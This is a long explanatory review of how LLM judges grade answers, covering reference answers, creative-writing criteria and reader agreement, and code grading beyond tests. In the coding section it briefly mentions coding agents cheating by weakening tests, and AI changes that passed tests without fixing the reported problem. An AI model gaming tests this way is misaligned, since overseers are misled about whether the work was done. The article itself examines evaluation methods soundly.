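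Yu and colleagues then compared several automatic methods with the judgments of four US legal experts, on answers by five models to 20 of the questions. DeCE's F2 scores correlated at 0.78 with the experts' F2 scores. A single overall score from the same judge model correlated at only 0.35, even when the judge's prompt included the reference answer. But the experts, like DeCE, had rated precision and recall separately, which puts a single overall score at a disadvantage. F2 also favors DeCE because it gives recall more weight than precision, and DeCE's recall scores tracked the experts' better than its precision scores did (0.80 against 0.69).

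GPTScore and G-Eval, two older judging methods, are fairer comparisons because they also produced separate precision and recall scores using the same judge model and reference answers. They reached 0.48 and 0.42, so DeCE's lead is still large. RAGChecker, which also splits answers into claims but treats all claims as equally important, reached only 0.38. Splitting an answer into claims therefore doesn't seem to be enough. Separating required from helpful points may explain the difference, although the study doesn't test that on its own.

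I would be wrong to read low precision in DeCE as a high rate of falsehoods.

The two models with the best recall, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had a median precision of only about 0.42, and the paper concludes that larger models are sometimes inaccurate. But it also notes that a legal question often has valid citations beyond those in the reference answer. A response that cites five good cases loses precision if the reference lists two, just as the response about Canberra did for naming Griffin. The scores alone therefore can't show whether a model made errors or was more thorough than the reference.

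DeCE is still used. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on adapting language models to professional work, describes using it to judge legal answers based on retrieved documents.

Other claim-level methods define their terms differently. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) splits an answer to a question about a legal document into "Legal Data Points" and can grade them with or without a reference answer. It calculates precision by dividing the number of correct, relevant points by the total of those points and the irrelevant ones. If the judge considered Griffin irrelevant, the Canberra response would score 3/4, and the false date wouldn't affect the score. Evaluators who use this formula need to count errors separately.

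In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, a model splits the reference answer into scoring points of differing importance. The more densely the reference is packed with information, the more points it yields and the shorter they are. Because the points differ in importance, leaving out the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne could lower the score more than leaving out the 100 miles. DeCE, by contrast, counts every required point equally.

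### How much does a human-written answer help?

HREF tests reference answers on a wider range of tasks, from closed questions to brainstorming and summaries. It is from December 2024 and its judges are now old, but few studies break down the effect of references by task type in such detail.

Lyu and colleagues assembled 438 instructions in 11 categories, each instruction with a human-written response. For each instruction, they picked responses from four models in a pool of 32 and paired each one with a response from Llama-3.1-405B, giving 1,752 pairs. They chose equal numbers of responses longer and shorter than Llama's, so that a judge couldn't do well just by favouring length. Sixteen screened annotators supplied four votes per pair, each for one response or a tie, without seeing the human-written response.

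The study measures agreement by leaving out one vote at a time and taking the majority of the rest. Suppose three annotators prefer response A and one prefers B. Whichever vote is left out, most of the other three are for A, so a judge that picks A scores 100% on this pair and a judge that picks B scores 0%. The study scores the annotators' agreement with each other by comparing each vote with the majority of the other three. The three votes for A match and the vote for B doesn't, so the annotators score 75%. A judge can therefore score higher than the annotators if it sides with the majority more reliably than one person does.

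The best judge was Llama-3.1-70B. These are its agreement rates in percent for some of the categories, along with those of a much simpler method and of the annotators:

| | Llama without reference | Llama with reference | Text similarity | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | 64.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
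| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 48.4 | 62.6 |
| All 11 categories | 66.2 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

The text-similarity method uses a small language model, RoBERTa-Large, to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The response whose embedding is closer to that of the human-written response wins, with no judging prompt involved.

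The reference raised Llama's agreement by 8.2 points on closed questions but lowered it on open questions, fact checking and brainstorming, so the average gain was only 1.7 points. Average agreement also rose for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo but fell for the smallest Llama judge. Lyu and colleagues suspect that a judge needs a certain level of ability to use a reference.

Their final method uses whichever approach scored best in each category: Llama with a reference for seven categories, Llama alone for brainstorming and summaries, and text similarity for open questions and fact checking. It reaches 69.4%, but the team chose the approaches and measured the result on the same pairs, which inflates the score. With about 40 instructions per category on average, some approaches probably won by luck, and the 1.5-point advantage over always using the reference could shrink on new data.

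The choice of text similarity for open questions looks particularly doubtful. Always picking the shorter response agreed with the annotators 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than text similarity did. When the team used the method to rank models on a larger set of 4,258 instructions, gpt4all-13b-snoozy, an early open model, had a win rate of 90.2% on open questions, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B with 84.3% and Mistral Large with 58.8%. Its win rate across all categories was 9.9%. Its high score on open questions probably reflects answers that resembled the human-written ones in length and style, rather than better answers. An embedding can pick up that resemblance more easily than a factual error.

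On closed questions, choosing the shorter response also matched the annotators 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for Llama without a reference. This fits the criterion of directness and shows that the judge added little before it saw the correct answer.

Human-written references helped the LLM judges more than GPT-4 Turbo's references did. Yet when Lyu and colleagues had the judges compare model responses with the human-written ones, every judge strongly preferred the models' responses. A person's answer can evidently be useful for checking facts even if the judge prefers a model's writing. HREF's prompt uses the human answer to check whether a response is factually correct, sounds natural and follows the instruction, but not to decide how helpful or pleasing the response is.

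### Should the judge get the annotators' guidelines?

HREF's judge works from almost the same guidelines as its annotators. Both consider whether a response follows the instruction, is helpful, sounds natural, is accurate and appeals to them aesthetically. To see whether this match matters, Lyu and colleagues swapped in parts of the prompts from AlpacaEval, an earlier test of instruction following. Llama-3.1-70B was the judge each time, with human-written references:

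| Guidelines | Examples in the prompt | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| HREF | HREF | 68.4% |
| HREF | AlpacaEval | 66.2% |
| HREF | None | 65.6% |
| AlpacaEval | None | 66.3% |

The last two rows don't support the paper's conclusion that judges agree better with people when both work from the same guidelines. Without examples, HREF's five detailed questions did slightly worse than AlpacaEval's prompt, which just asks for the ranking that most people would give. The best prompt leads because of its examples, which show the judge how to apply the guidelines and use the reference. The differences between the prompts are small.

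### When references help Themis and when they don't

Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on Themis, with single-response grading in place of pairwise comparison. Their partial-credit measure of agreement with human scores is called Agr(2,2), and it averages the following credit over all responses:

credit = 1 / (d + 1)² if d < 2, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the difference between the two scores. If people give four responses 4, 2, 5 and 3 points and the judge gives them 4, 3, 5 and 1, the credits are 1, 0.25, 1 and 0, and Agr(2,2) is their average, 2.25 / 4 ≈ 0.56. In the general form, Agr(p,q), p is the difference at which credit reaches zero, and q sets how steeply credit falls.

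The experiment used two test sets. AlignBench consists of real user instructions, with references that GPT-4 drafted and people then improved. SynUI consists of machine-written instructions, with GPT-4's own responses as references. The table gives Agr(2,2) without and with the reference:

| Scenario | AlignBench | SynUI |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | 0.484 → 0.576 | 0.548 → 0.561 |
| Maths | 0.522 → 0.589 | 0.433 → 0.455 |
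| Open questions | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.616 → 0.717 |
| Creative writing | 0.560 → 0.550 | 0.659 → 0.698 |
| Informative and professional writing | 0.697 → 0.696 | 0.566 → 0.625 |
| Role-playing | 0.689 → 0.705 | 0.653 → 0.590 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.449 → 0.513 | 0.702 → 0.689 |
| Translation | 0.510 → 0.645 | 0.556 → 0.539 |
| All scenarios | 0.559 → 0.618 | 0.582 → 0.584 |

On AlignBench, references helped with closed questions, maths, reading comprehension and translation, where a response is largely right or wrong, but made almost no difference to open questions and writing. Hu and colleagues suggest that in open-ended tasks a reference can mislead the judge into undervaluing good responses that differ from it.

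They report similar trends on SynUI, but the numbers don't really support this. The largest gain there, 0.101, was for open questions, and both kinds of writing gained more than closed questions or maths. Role-playing lost 0.063, as the theory predicts, but reading comprehension, translation and programming also lost a little. The result for open questions comes from only 138 responses, so it could be partly chance. Even so, it doesn't support a rule that open questions never need references.

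The quality of the references may explain much of the difference between the test sets. People had corrected AlignBench's references, whereas SynUI's came from GPT-4 and could contain its mistakes. Themis had also been trained to grade using GPT-4, so a GPT-4 reference adds little on a maths problem that GPT-4 gets wrong. On open questions, Themis also had more room to improve on SynUI than on AlignBench, where it scored 0.791 without any help.

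### Do stronger judges still need references?

A reference answer adds little when a judge already picks the right response. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, the gains of the 11 open models varied widely around the average. In pairwise comparisons with a basic prompt, Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, agreed with people 47.0% of the time. A better prompt raised this to 61.2%, and adding a reference from GPT-4o raised it to 69.6%. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 85.2% to 85.6% with the better prompt and to 85.9% with the reference.

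How the prompt presents the reference also matters. Adding GPT-4o's answer to a basic prompt, with little explanation of how to use it, raised the average only from 72.3% to 74.0%. The study's own prompt, which tells the judge to check facts, especially numbers, against the reference and to count extra content against a response, reached 79.1%. A nearly identical prompt without a reference reached 73.7%. Penalising extra content suits a question about a capital city, but for advice on buying a car, the judge could mark down a response for a useful point that the reference lacks.

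A reference from a weak model does little to help a strong judge. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, average accuracy on four test sets was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was the judge and used its own references, its average accuracy on all five sets rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%.

To test whether better references would help such a judge, an expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references for a difficult test set of 319 pairs, in which the worse response is designed to look attractive. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and accuracy for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, rose from 86.7% to 88.6%. However, the team chose the 23 cases from those GPT-4o had got wrong, so its score could hardly have fallen. GPT-4.1's gain is better evidence, but it amounts to about six pairs, and the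 two models probably make many of the same mistakes.

A reference can also help a judge assess quality without being the correct answer. *SCAN* (2025) has judges score single responses on separate criteria and compare them with baseline answers from other models. Adding the baselines raised the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a judge from 64.7% to 69.6%. Baselines give the judge a point of comparison when choosing between, say, a 6 and an 8, even for open questions that have no correct answer.

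## What criteria are used for creative writing, and do human readers agree with the scores?

A request for a poem about autumn has no correct answer, so the judge needs a description of what makes a poem good. The criteria in different papers overlap a lot. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2026) tested whether judges agree with Reddit users about short stories, and one of its judging prompts lists originality, imagery, emotional impact, coherence and technical skill. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu et al., 2025) used creativity, style and emotional resonance. Other criteria suit only one genre. For science fiction, *LLM Review* (2026) lists scientific concepts, speculative logic, character depth, world-building, and ethical and philosophical themes.

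Many of these criteria concern originality, voice, coherence or emotional effect. Evaluators usually also care about fit to the brief, meaning whether the response does what the user asked. All five are hard to turn into items that a judge can check:

| Quality | An item a judge could check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | Does the story avoid stock phrases? | A worn-out plot in fresh words passes |
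| Voice | Does the child narrator use simple words? | Whether it sounds like one particular child |
| Coherence | Do people and objects stay where the story put them? | A story can keep its facts straight and go nowhere |
| Emotional effect | Does a character lose something important? | Whether the reader cares |
| Fit to the brief | Does the poem have eight lines? | Whether it suits the occasion the user had in mind |

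Coherence is the easiest criterion to check. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation, describes a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair. Originality is harder to judge because it depends on what else has been written. A judge that sees only one story can't detect whether 40 other models used the same twist for the same prompt. Judging emotional effect requires predicting how a reader will feel.

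*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a more basic objection from Zou and Xu. An evaluator chooses the criteria before reading, but a good story may succeed in a way that nobody thought to list.

Some evaluators have tried many narrow criteria instead of a few broad ones. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes a test of judges that uses 36 criteria for good and bad writing. The TTCW, a creativity test for stories, has 14 yes-or-no items. According to *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), people agree only moderately on the single items but strongly on the overall result. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays likewise agreed more on the total score than on the two creativity criteria. The total is therefore more trustworthy than any single item, so the items are a less reliable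 guide to what is wrong with a story.

### Obeying the brief and writing well

Surge AI's example of a poor checklist is for an eight-line poem about the moon. It asks whether the response is a poem, whether it has eight lines and whether it is about the moon. Suppose a response starts like this and has six more lines of the same kind:

> The moon is round, the moon is bright,
> it shines on all of us at night.

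It gets full marks. A seven-line poem that changed how a reader thought about moonlight would fail an item.

A pair of stories from LitBench shows the same problem. The prompt asks for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In one story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone and pours out shampoo. In the other, Satan finally defeats God, and the last words reveal that the scene takes place in an asylum. Both stories have a twist and meet the word limit, at 50 and 48 words respectively, so those requirements don't determine which is better. The singer story got more upvotes, even though it slips between past and present tense, which a criterion for technical skill would penalise.

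Some benchmarks deliberately set demanding briefs. The one described on Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page requires models to work ten assigned elements into a short story. A panel of LLM judges previously scored each story from 0 to 10, but the benchmark now compares stories in pairs.

### WritingBench

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei et al., 2025, NeurIPS) uses criteria that a model writes for each prompt. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts (555 in English and 445 in Chinese) across 6 domains and 100 subdomains. Language models drafted the prompts and added requirements for style, format or length. Thirty annotators collected source material such as financial statements, and five experts removed unrealistic prompts and revised the others.

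Claude 3.7 first writes five criteria for each prompt, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what the different scores mean. For a friendly bedtime story of under 500 words about a child who fears the dark, the criteria might cover tone, length, the treatment of the fear, plot and language. Human annotators check that the criteria are reasonable. A judge then scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion and justifies each score. The overall score is the average. To make grading cheaper, Wu and colleagues trained a critic model on about 155,000 of Claude's gradings, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

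The method agrees with people 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two fixed sets of criteria. The preprint of *WritingBench* (2025), which had 1,239 prompts, gives more detail. Five annotators with linguistic training compared two models' responses to each of 300 prompts and could call a tie. Agreement with them depended on both the criteria and the judge:

| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
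|---|---|---|
| One fixed set for all prompts | 69% | 65% |
| A fixed set for each domain, written by experts | 40% | 59% |
| Five generated for each prompt | 79% | 87% |

An early version of the critic model reached 83%. The preprint attributes the poor result for domain criteria to the variety of tasks within each domain. That may be part of the reason, but ChatGPT probably also had trouble applying the criteria, since two judges with the same criteria differed by 19 points.

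Generated criteria have a large advantage with both judges. However, the annotators had to choose a response based on the prompt's requirements, which are also the source of the criteria. The test therefore favours a judge that closely checks those requirements, which may not be the best judge of literary quality. The test was also easy for the critic model, because its training data used the benchmark's own prompts and criteria.

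Only 183 of the 1,000 prompts belong to Literature & Arts. Finance & Business has 210, Politics & Law 201, Academic & Engineering 167, Advertising & Marketing 128 and Education 111. Even if every advertising prompt counts as creative, about two-thirds of the benchmark is not creative writing. The preprint's agreement figures combine all the domains. If its 300 prompts had the same mix, only about 55 were literary, and a judge could do badly on all of them and still reach 80% agreement overall.

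When prompts asked for a particular style, models scored higher on the criteria about style than on the other criteria. GPT-4o averaged 8.0 on the style criteria and 6.9 on all five, while Claude 3.7 averaged 8.6 and 7.9. Most of the remaining criteria concern content, such as depth and the use of source material.

### Do judges and readers prefer the same stories?

LitBench consists entirely of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. Older stories have more time to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the newer story won. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed more pairs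 until length no longer predicted the winner, which left 2,480 pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, picking the winner 73% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 70% and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 58%. Models of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B reached 78% after training on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum.

These labels are noisy. A story with 14 upvotes can beat one with 10, even though a few different visitors could have reversed the result. Votes also depend on humour, timing and the writer's reputation. When the team read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a surprising turn or a good joke, while many losers felt dry or had too many characters. The best trained model had learned the voters' taste better than good writing in general. It scored 67% on one of five other test sets, which largely contain edited text from language models, and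 between 47% and 54% on the other four.

New stories written by models were also harder to judge. The team generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and had the trained model pick the best and worst. Crowd workers preferred its "best" story only 56.4% of the time. In the 2025 preprint of *LitBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

Ying and colleagues studied what judges do when neither response contains an obvious mistake. Twenty models wrote responses to prompts in eight genres, and the team removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical errors or clear violations of the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (creative enough to publish). The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs. Ying and colleagues criticise WritingBench for mixing creative and functional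 tasks, but their own benchmark also includes functional genres, such as meeting minutes and product manuals.

Fourteen LLM judges chose the same text as the annotators in an average of 53.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing. In English, Doubao 1.5 Pro scored highest at 68.7%, while Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Results also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.0% on English poetry but 34.8% on scripts, although the percentages imply only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on those scripts, so they may share a preference that the annotators don't have, but 23 pairs are too few to be sure.

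The two benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether a judge should write out its reasoning before deciding. In LitBench, training a judge to do so lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. In WritingPreferenceBench, a small trained judge that reasons before deciding scored highest, with 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning, but two related models that also reason reached only 56.8% and 62.5%, so something else must account for much of its lead.

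All the judges named here date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

### A preference for ornate and model-like prose

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared an LLM judge with human readers on 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Neither the readers nor the judge knew who had written what. They rated 11 qualities from 1 to 5, including these:

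| | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the AI and human stories about equally overall, except that they rated the AI stories higher on elaboration and authenticity. The LLM judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so an evaluator can't use its creativity scores to determine which model writes best. The creativity gap looks small only because the human stories also scored close to the maximum.

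On the human stories, the judge's scores correlated weakly, if at all, with the readers'. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The scale is probably part of the problem, since a judge that gives nearly everything a 5 can barely rank the stories, and pairwise comparison might have revealed more. But the judge's creativity scores also seem to measure something different from the readers'. They were most closely related to its elaboration scores, while the readers' creativity scores were more closely related to novelty, originality, surprise and value.

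Tutone and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model. The judge model tended to score stories higher for originality and novelty when they were more predictable to it. This is nearly the opposite of what those words mean, though human readers also slightly preferred predictable prose.

According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, the EQ-Bench creative writing leaderboard has each model respond to 32 prompts three times, then combines rubric scores with pairwise comparisons. The judge is a Claude 3.7 model. In an example from the leaderboard, Surge AI gave this judge two responses to a request for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. The first story had four metaphors in its first five sentences and followed its narrator through law school, two novels and a divorce. Surge's expert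 writers unanimously preferred the second.

EQ-Bench's judge chose the first. It marks the strength of each preference with plus signs:

| Criterion | Preferred story | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Character authenticity and insight | First | +++++ |
| Interesting and original | First | ++++ |
| Writing quality | First | ++++ |
| Coherence | First | +++ |
| Instruction following | First | ++++ |
| World and atmosphere | First | ++++ |
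| Avoids clichés | First | ++++ |
| Avoids verbosity | Second | + |
| Avoids poetic overload | Second | ++ |

EQ-Bench's rubric has a criterion against purple prose, and the judge noticed this fault in the first story. But the story's metaphors seem to have raised its marks on several other criteria, and it won by 28 plus signs to 3. Adding another such criterion would hardly change that result. The judge also preferred the first story for following instructions, although most of its plot takes place after the transition the user asked about.

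In another of Surge's examples, a distraught mother wants help with a text message. The judge praised the worse reply for its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure" and its richer picture of the relationship. These strengths of an essay or a novel look odd in a text message.

Surge reports that EQ-Bench's judge agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. The wording suggests that this is the lowest figure from several comparisons, and Surge promotes its own human-graded leaderboard as the alternative. Low agreement is still consistent with what professional writers dislike about model prose. *Fabula* (2026) lists clichés, repetition, a lack of subtext and moralistic endings. A judge trained on data similar to the writing model's may not penalize these faults.

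### Do the judges fail, or do readers disagree?

These results may mean that LLM judges are bad at judging creative writing, since they reward surface features, score model prose too highly and do little better than guessing once the obvious mistakes are gone. Or they may mean that no judge could do much better, because readers don't agree with each other either. HREF's annotators reached only 62.6% agreement on brainstorming. Publishers and prize judges can disagree too. In 1975, Houghton Mifflin praised the style of a retyped copy of *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's National Book Award winner, submitted under a pseudonym, but rejected it.

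Psychologists have found much more agreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile in which raters agreed very closely on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. The two findings are compatible because a class of teenagers probably includes both very weak and very good writers, whereas two strong language models may produce stories of nearly the same quality, which readers find harder to agree on.

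Agreement with human readers also depends on who the readers are. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers compare human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The lay readers preferred the AI text, while the writers preferred the human text until the models had been fine-tuned on good books. A judge that favors model prose could therefore agree with the public and disagree with experts. Crowd ratings can also be a poor standard, though the evidence here comes from news-style summaries rather than stories. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two LLM judges agreed with experts on coherence, consistency and relevance far more than crowd workers did.

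The limit that disagreement sets can be calculated. Suppose 70% of readers prefer story A to story B. Two readers picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If 70% of readers prefer response A to response B, two random readers agree 58% of the time, but a judge that always picks A matches a random reader 70% of the time. So when readers agree with each other 58% of the time, a perfect judge would match them about 70% of the time, or a little less if some pairs are more divisive than others. A judge that matches readers only 58% of the time can still improve, even though it has reached "human-level agreement".

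*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) measured agreement on AI-written research reports. Experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, and the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. That is almost the highest rate possible given how often the experts disagreed, so their disagreement explains nearly all of the judge's apparent errors. But the study used only ten pairs, so the judge's true rate could be from 54% to 80%, and a judge that evaluates research well may not evaluate fiction well.

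For stories, the existing evidence suggests that both sides are partly right. On LitBench, the trained models beat the best untrained judge by five points, so the labels contain a pattern that the judge missed, though some of that pattern is Reddit's taste in jokes. On WritingPreferenceBench, one model scored 81.8%, which suggests that noisy labels can't explain an average near 54%. But that model may have picked up on something other than quality, such as length. The benchmark is supposed to control for length, yet the lengths of the preferred English responses varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones. Crowd workers only weakly preferred the trained model's choices among LitBench's new AI stories, which could mean that the model chose badly or that the readers had no shared preference.

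A better test would have several experts and several lay readers compare the same pairs of stories, and repeat some pairs weeks later to see how often people contradict themselves. If experts agreed with each other 80% of the time and the judge agreed with them 55% of the time, the problem would be with the judge. If experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time and the judge agreed with them 68% of the time, the judge would have little room to improve. Agreement among LLM judges can't replace this comparison. In *SAGE* (2026), model evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time on literary interpretation, but they could all be missing the same things.

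## How is coding graded when tests do not settle everything?

Code differs from a poem or a piece of advice in that an evaluator can run it. A unit test calls a piece of code with a chosen input and checks the result, for example that a sorting function turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. If the function returns anything else, nobody needs a judge's opinion. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, and most coding requests involve more than that:

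| Part of the response | What a test can check | What it leaves to a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Results for the chosen inputs | Every other input |
| Fit to an ambiguous request | One reading, such as sorting customers by surname | Whether the user meant that reading |
| Efficiency | Running time on a chosen workload | Whether real workloads look like that |
| Security | Attacks that somebody has thought of | Weaknesses that nobody has tried |
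| Scope of the change | Whether existing features still work | Whether the edits go beyond the request |
| Readability | Formatting rules | Whether another programmer could follow the code |
| Explanation | Nothing | Whether it is true and useful |

Many requests, such as one for a script that renames holiday photos, come with no tests. The judge then has to assess the middle column too, unless the evaluator writes tests first.

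Tests can also miss the property they are meant to check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines attempts by coding agents (LLMs that edit and run code on their own) to make software faster. For 17 of 28 changes that projects had accepted, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives an idea of how much tests miss. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from Python projects, each with tests for the fix. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half of the passing changes, even after an adjustment for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of human changes that had actually been merged). Some rejections were for poor code quality, but others were for breaking other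 code or not fixing the reported problem, failures the tests had missed. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no reviewer feedback.

### What goes into a coding rubric

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, tested LLM judges on students' programs. One of their rubrics is a 100-mark scheme from earlier research:

- program format, 10 marks
- time complexity (how running time grows with the size of the input), 15 marks
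- space complexity (the same for memory), 15 marks
- correctness in general, 30 marks
- correctness in edge cases, such as an empty list, 30 marks

Changes to existing software need other criteria. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) groups its criteria under four headings. "File change" covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, and "spec alignment" covers whether they do what the problem report requires. "Integrity" covers cheating, such as weakening a test, as well as unrelated changes. "Runtime" covers how the changed code should behave when it runs.

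The generic MT-Bench rubric includes accuracy, but it also rewards depth, creativity and level of detail, which can be faults in a change to working software. A judge using it might give extra credit to a response that fixes a bug and also reorganises three other files, but the same response loses marks under Raghavendra and colleagues' headings. Neither the marking scheme nor the four headings covers security, so an evaluator who cares about it has to add it.

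*Trace2Eval* (2026) has eleven criteria in three groups, weighted using expert opinion: accuracy (50%), code quality (35%) and user experience (15%). Four of the eleven, including the user interface, require evidence from the running program, so a judge that reads only the code can't assess them properly.

### A method that ignores its own input

One of Pathak and colleagues' exam questions asks students to write a Java method that reads cricket players from a file and returns them as a list. The method receives the name of the file as an input. One student's method ignores that name and always opens `InputCricketData.csv`. The submitted code doesn't compile because of an unrelated mistake in how it creates the list, but suppose the student corrects that. The grade now depends on who or what is grading:

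| Grading method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Tests that all use `InputCricketData.csv` | Full marks |
| Generic rubric | A high score, unless the judge happens to notice the fixed name |
| The 100-mark coding scheme | Some of the 60 marks for correctness lost, if the judge thinks of other files |
| The rubric for this question | 8 out of 9, because the method doesn't "open the specified file" |

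The last rubric at least points the judge to the file name, but it doesn't guarantee how the judge will mark it. The two human graders used the same rubric and gave the student the mark for the file name, perhaps because the exam involved only one file. They deducted a mark for the list instead.

Each of the nine steps is worth one mark, so ignoring the file name costs no more than forgetting to close the file. Raghavendra and colleagues give each criterion a weight *w* from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). The score is the weighted share of criteria that the code meets, where *s* is 1 for a criterion it meets and 0 for one it doesn't:

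score = Σ(w × s) / Σw

If opening the right file had a weight of 3 and the other eight steps each had a weight of 1, the student's score would fall from 8/9 ≈ 0.89 to 8/11 ≈ 0.73.

Once somebody has noticed the problem, a judge is no longer needed, because a new test that calls the method with a different file name will fail.

### Rubrics for a single programming question

Pathak and colleagues compared general and question-specific rubrics on 230 student programs: 80 answers to the Java exam and 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. One of these problems is to check whether two words are anagrams, and its rubric lists three methods with four marks for each. The judge first identifies which method the student used.

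They also tried a method from Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, who had LLMs judge whether code was correct without any tests. The table shows how closely each approach's marks followed the human marks, as a Pearson correlation, where 1 means that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line:

| | Java exam | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and Zhang's method, no rubric | 0.717 | 0.423 |
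| The 100-mark scheme | 0.844 | 0.470 |
| General rubric, combined verdicts | 0.904 | 0.562 |
| Question-specific rubric, combined verdicts | 0.900 | 0.825 |

The question-specific rubric made a large difference on the algorithm problems but none on the exam. The exam left little room for different approaches, and the judge also received a model solution, which most answers resembled. A model solution is less useful when students can solve a problem in several ways. On programming, reference answers slightly lowered Themis's agreement with human scores.

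As in the tests of Themis, the human graders had worked from the same criteria as the judge, which favours the question-specific rubric here.

The judge graded less accurately when it saw one item of the exam rubric at a time than when it saw the whole rubric in a single prompt. Grading item by item, it gave an average of 11.5 marks too few out of 35, because it tended to give no mark for anything short of perfect. With the whole rubric, it gave about 3 marks too many.

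### Can a judge recognise broken code by reading it?

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of responses to programming contest problems. In most pairs, one program passes every test and the other fails at least one. The rest are pairs of proposed test cases, only one of which has the right expected output. The judge has to pick the correct response without running any code, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

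| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prometheus-14B, trained specifically for judging | 57.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model | 65.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model | 82.1% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better. They were also newer, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Of two judges from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 family, the one with extra training on code reached 57.2%, and the one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reached 67.7%.

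Even Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 62% on the "hard" code generation pairs, but these were bound to produce low scores because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the leading judges got a pair wrong. It is more worrying that the order of the two responses changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 90% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only about 70% on programs it had written itself. Its own mistakes may be subtler, or it may miss the same errors when judging code that it missed when writing it.

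Scoring programs one at a time was no solution, since about half of the pairs ended in a tie.

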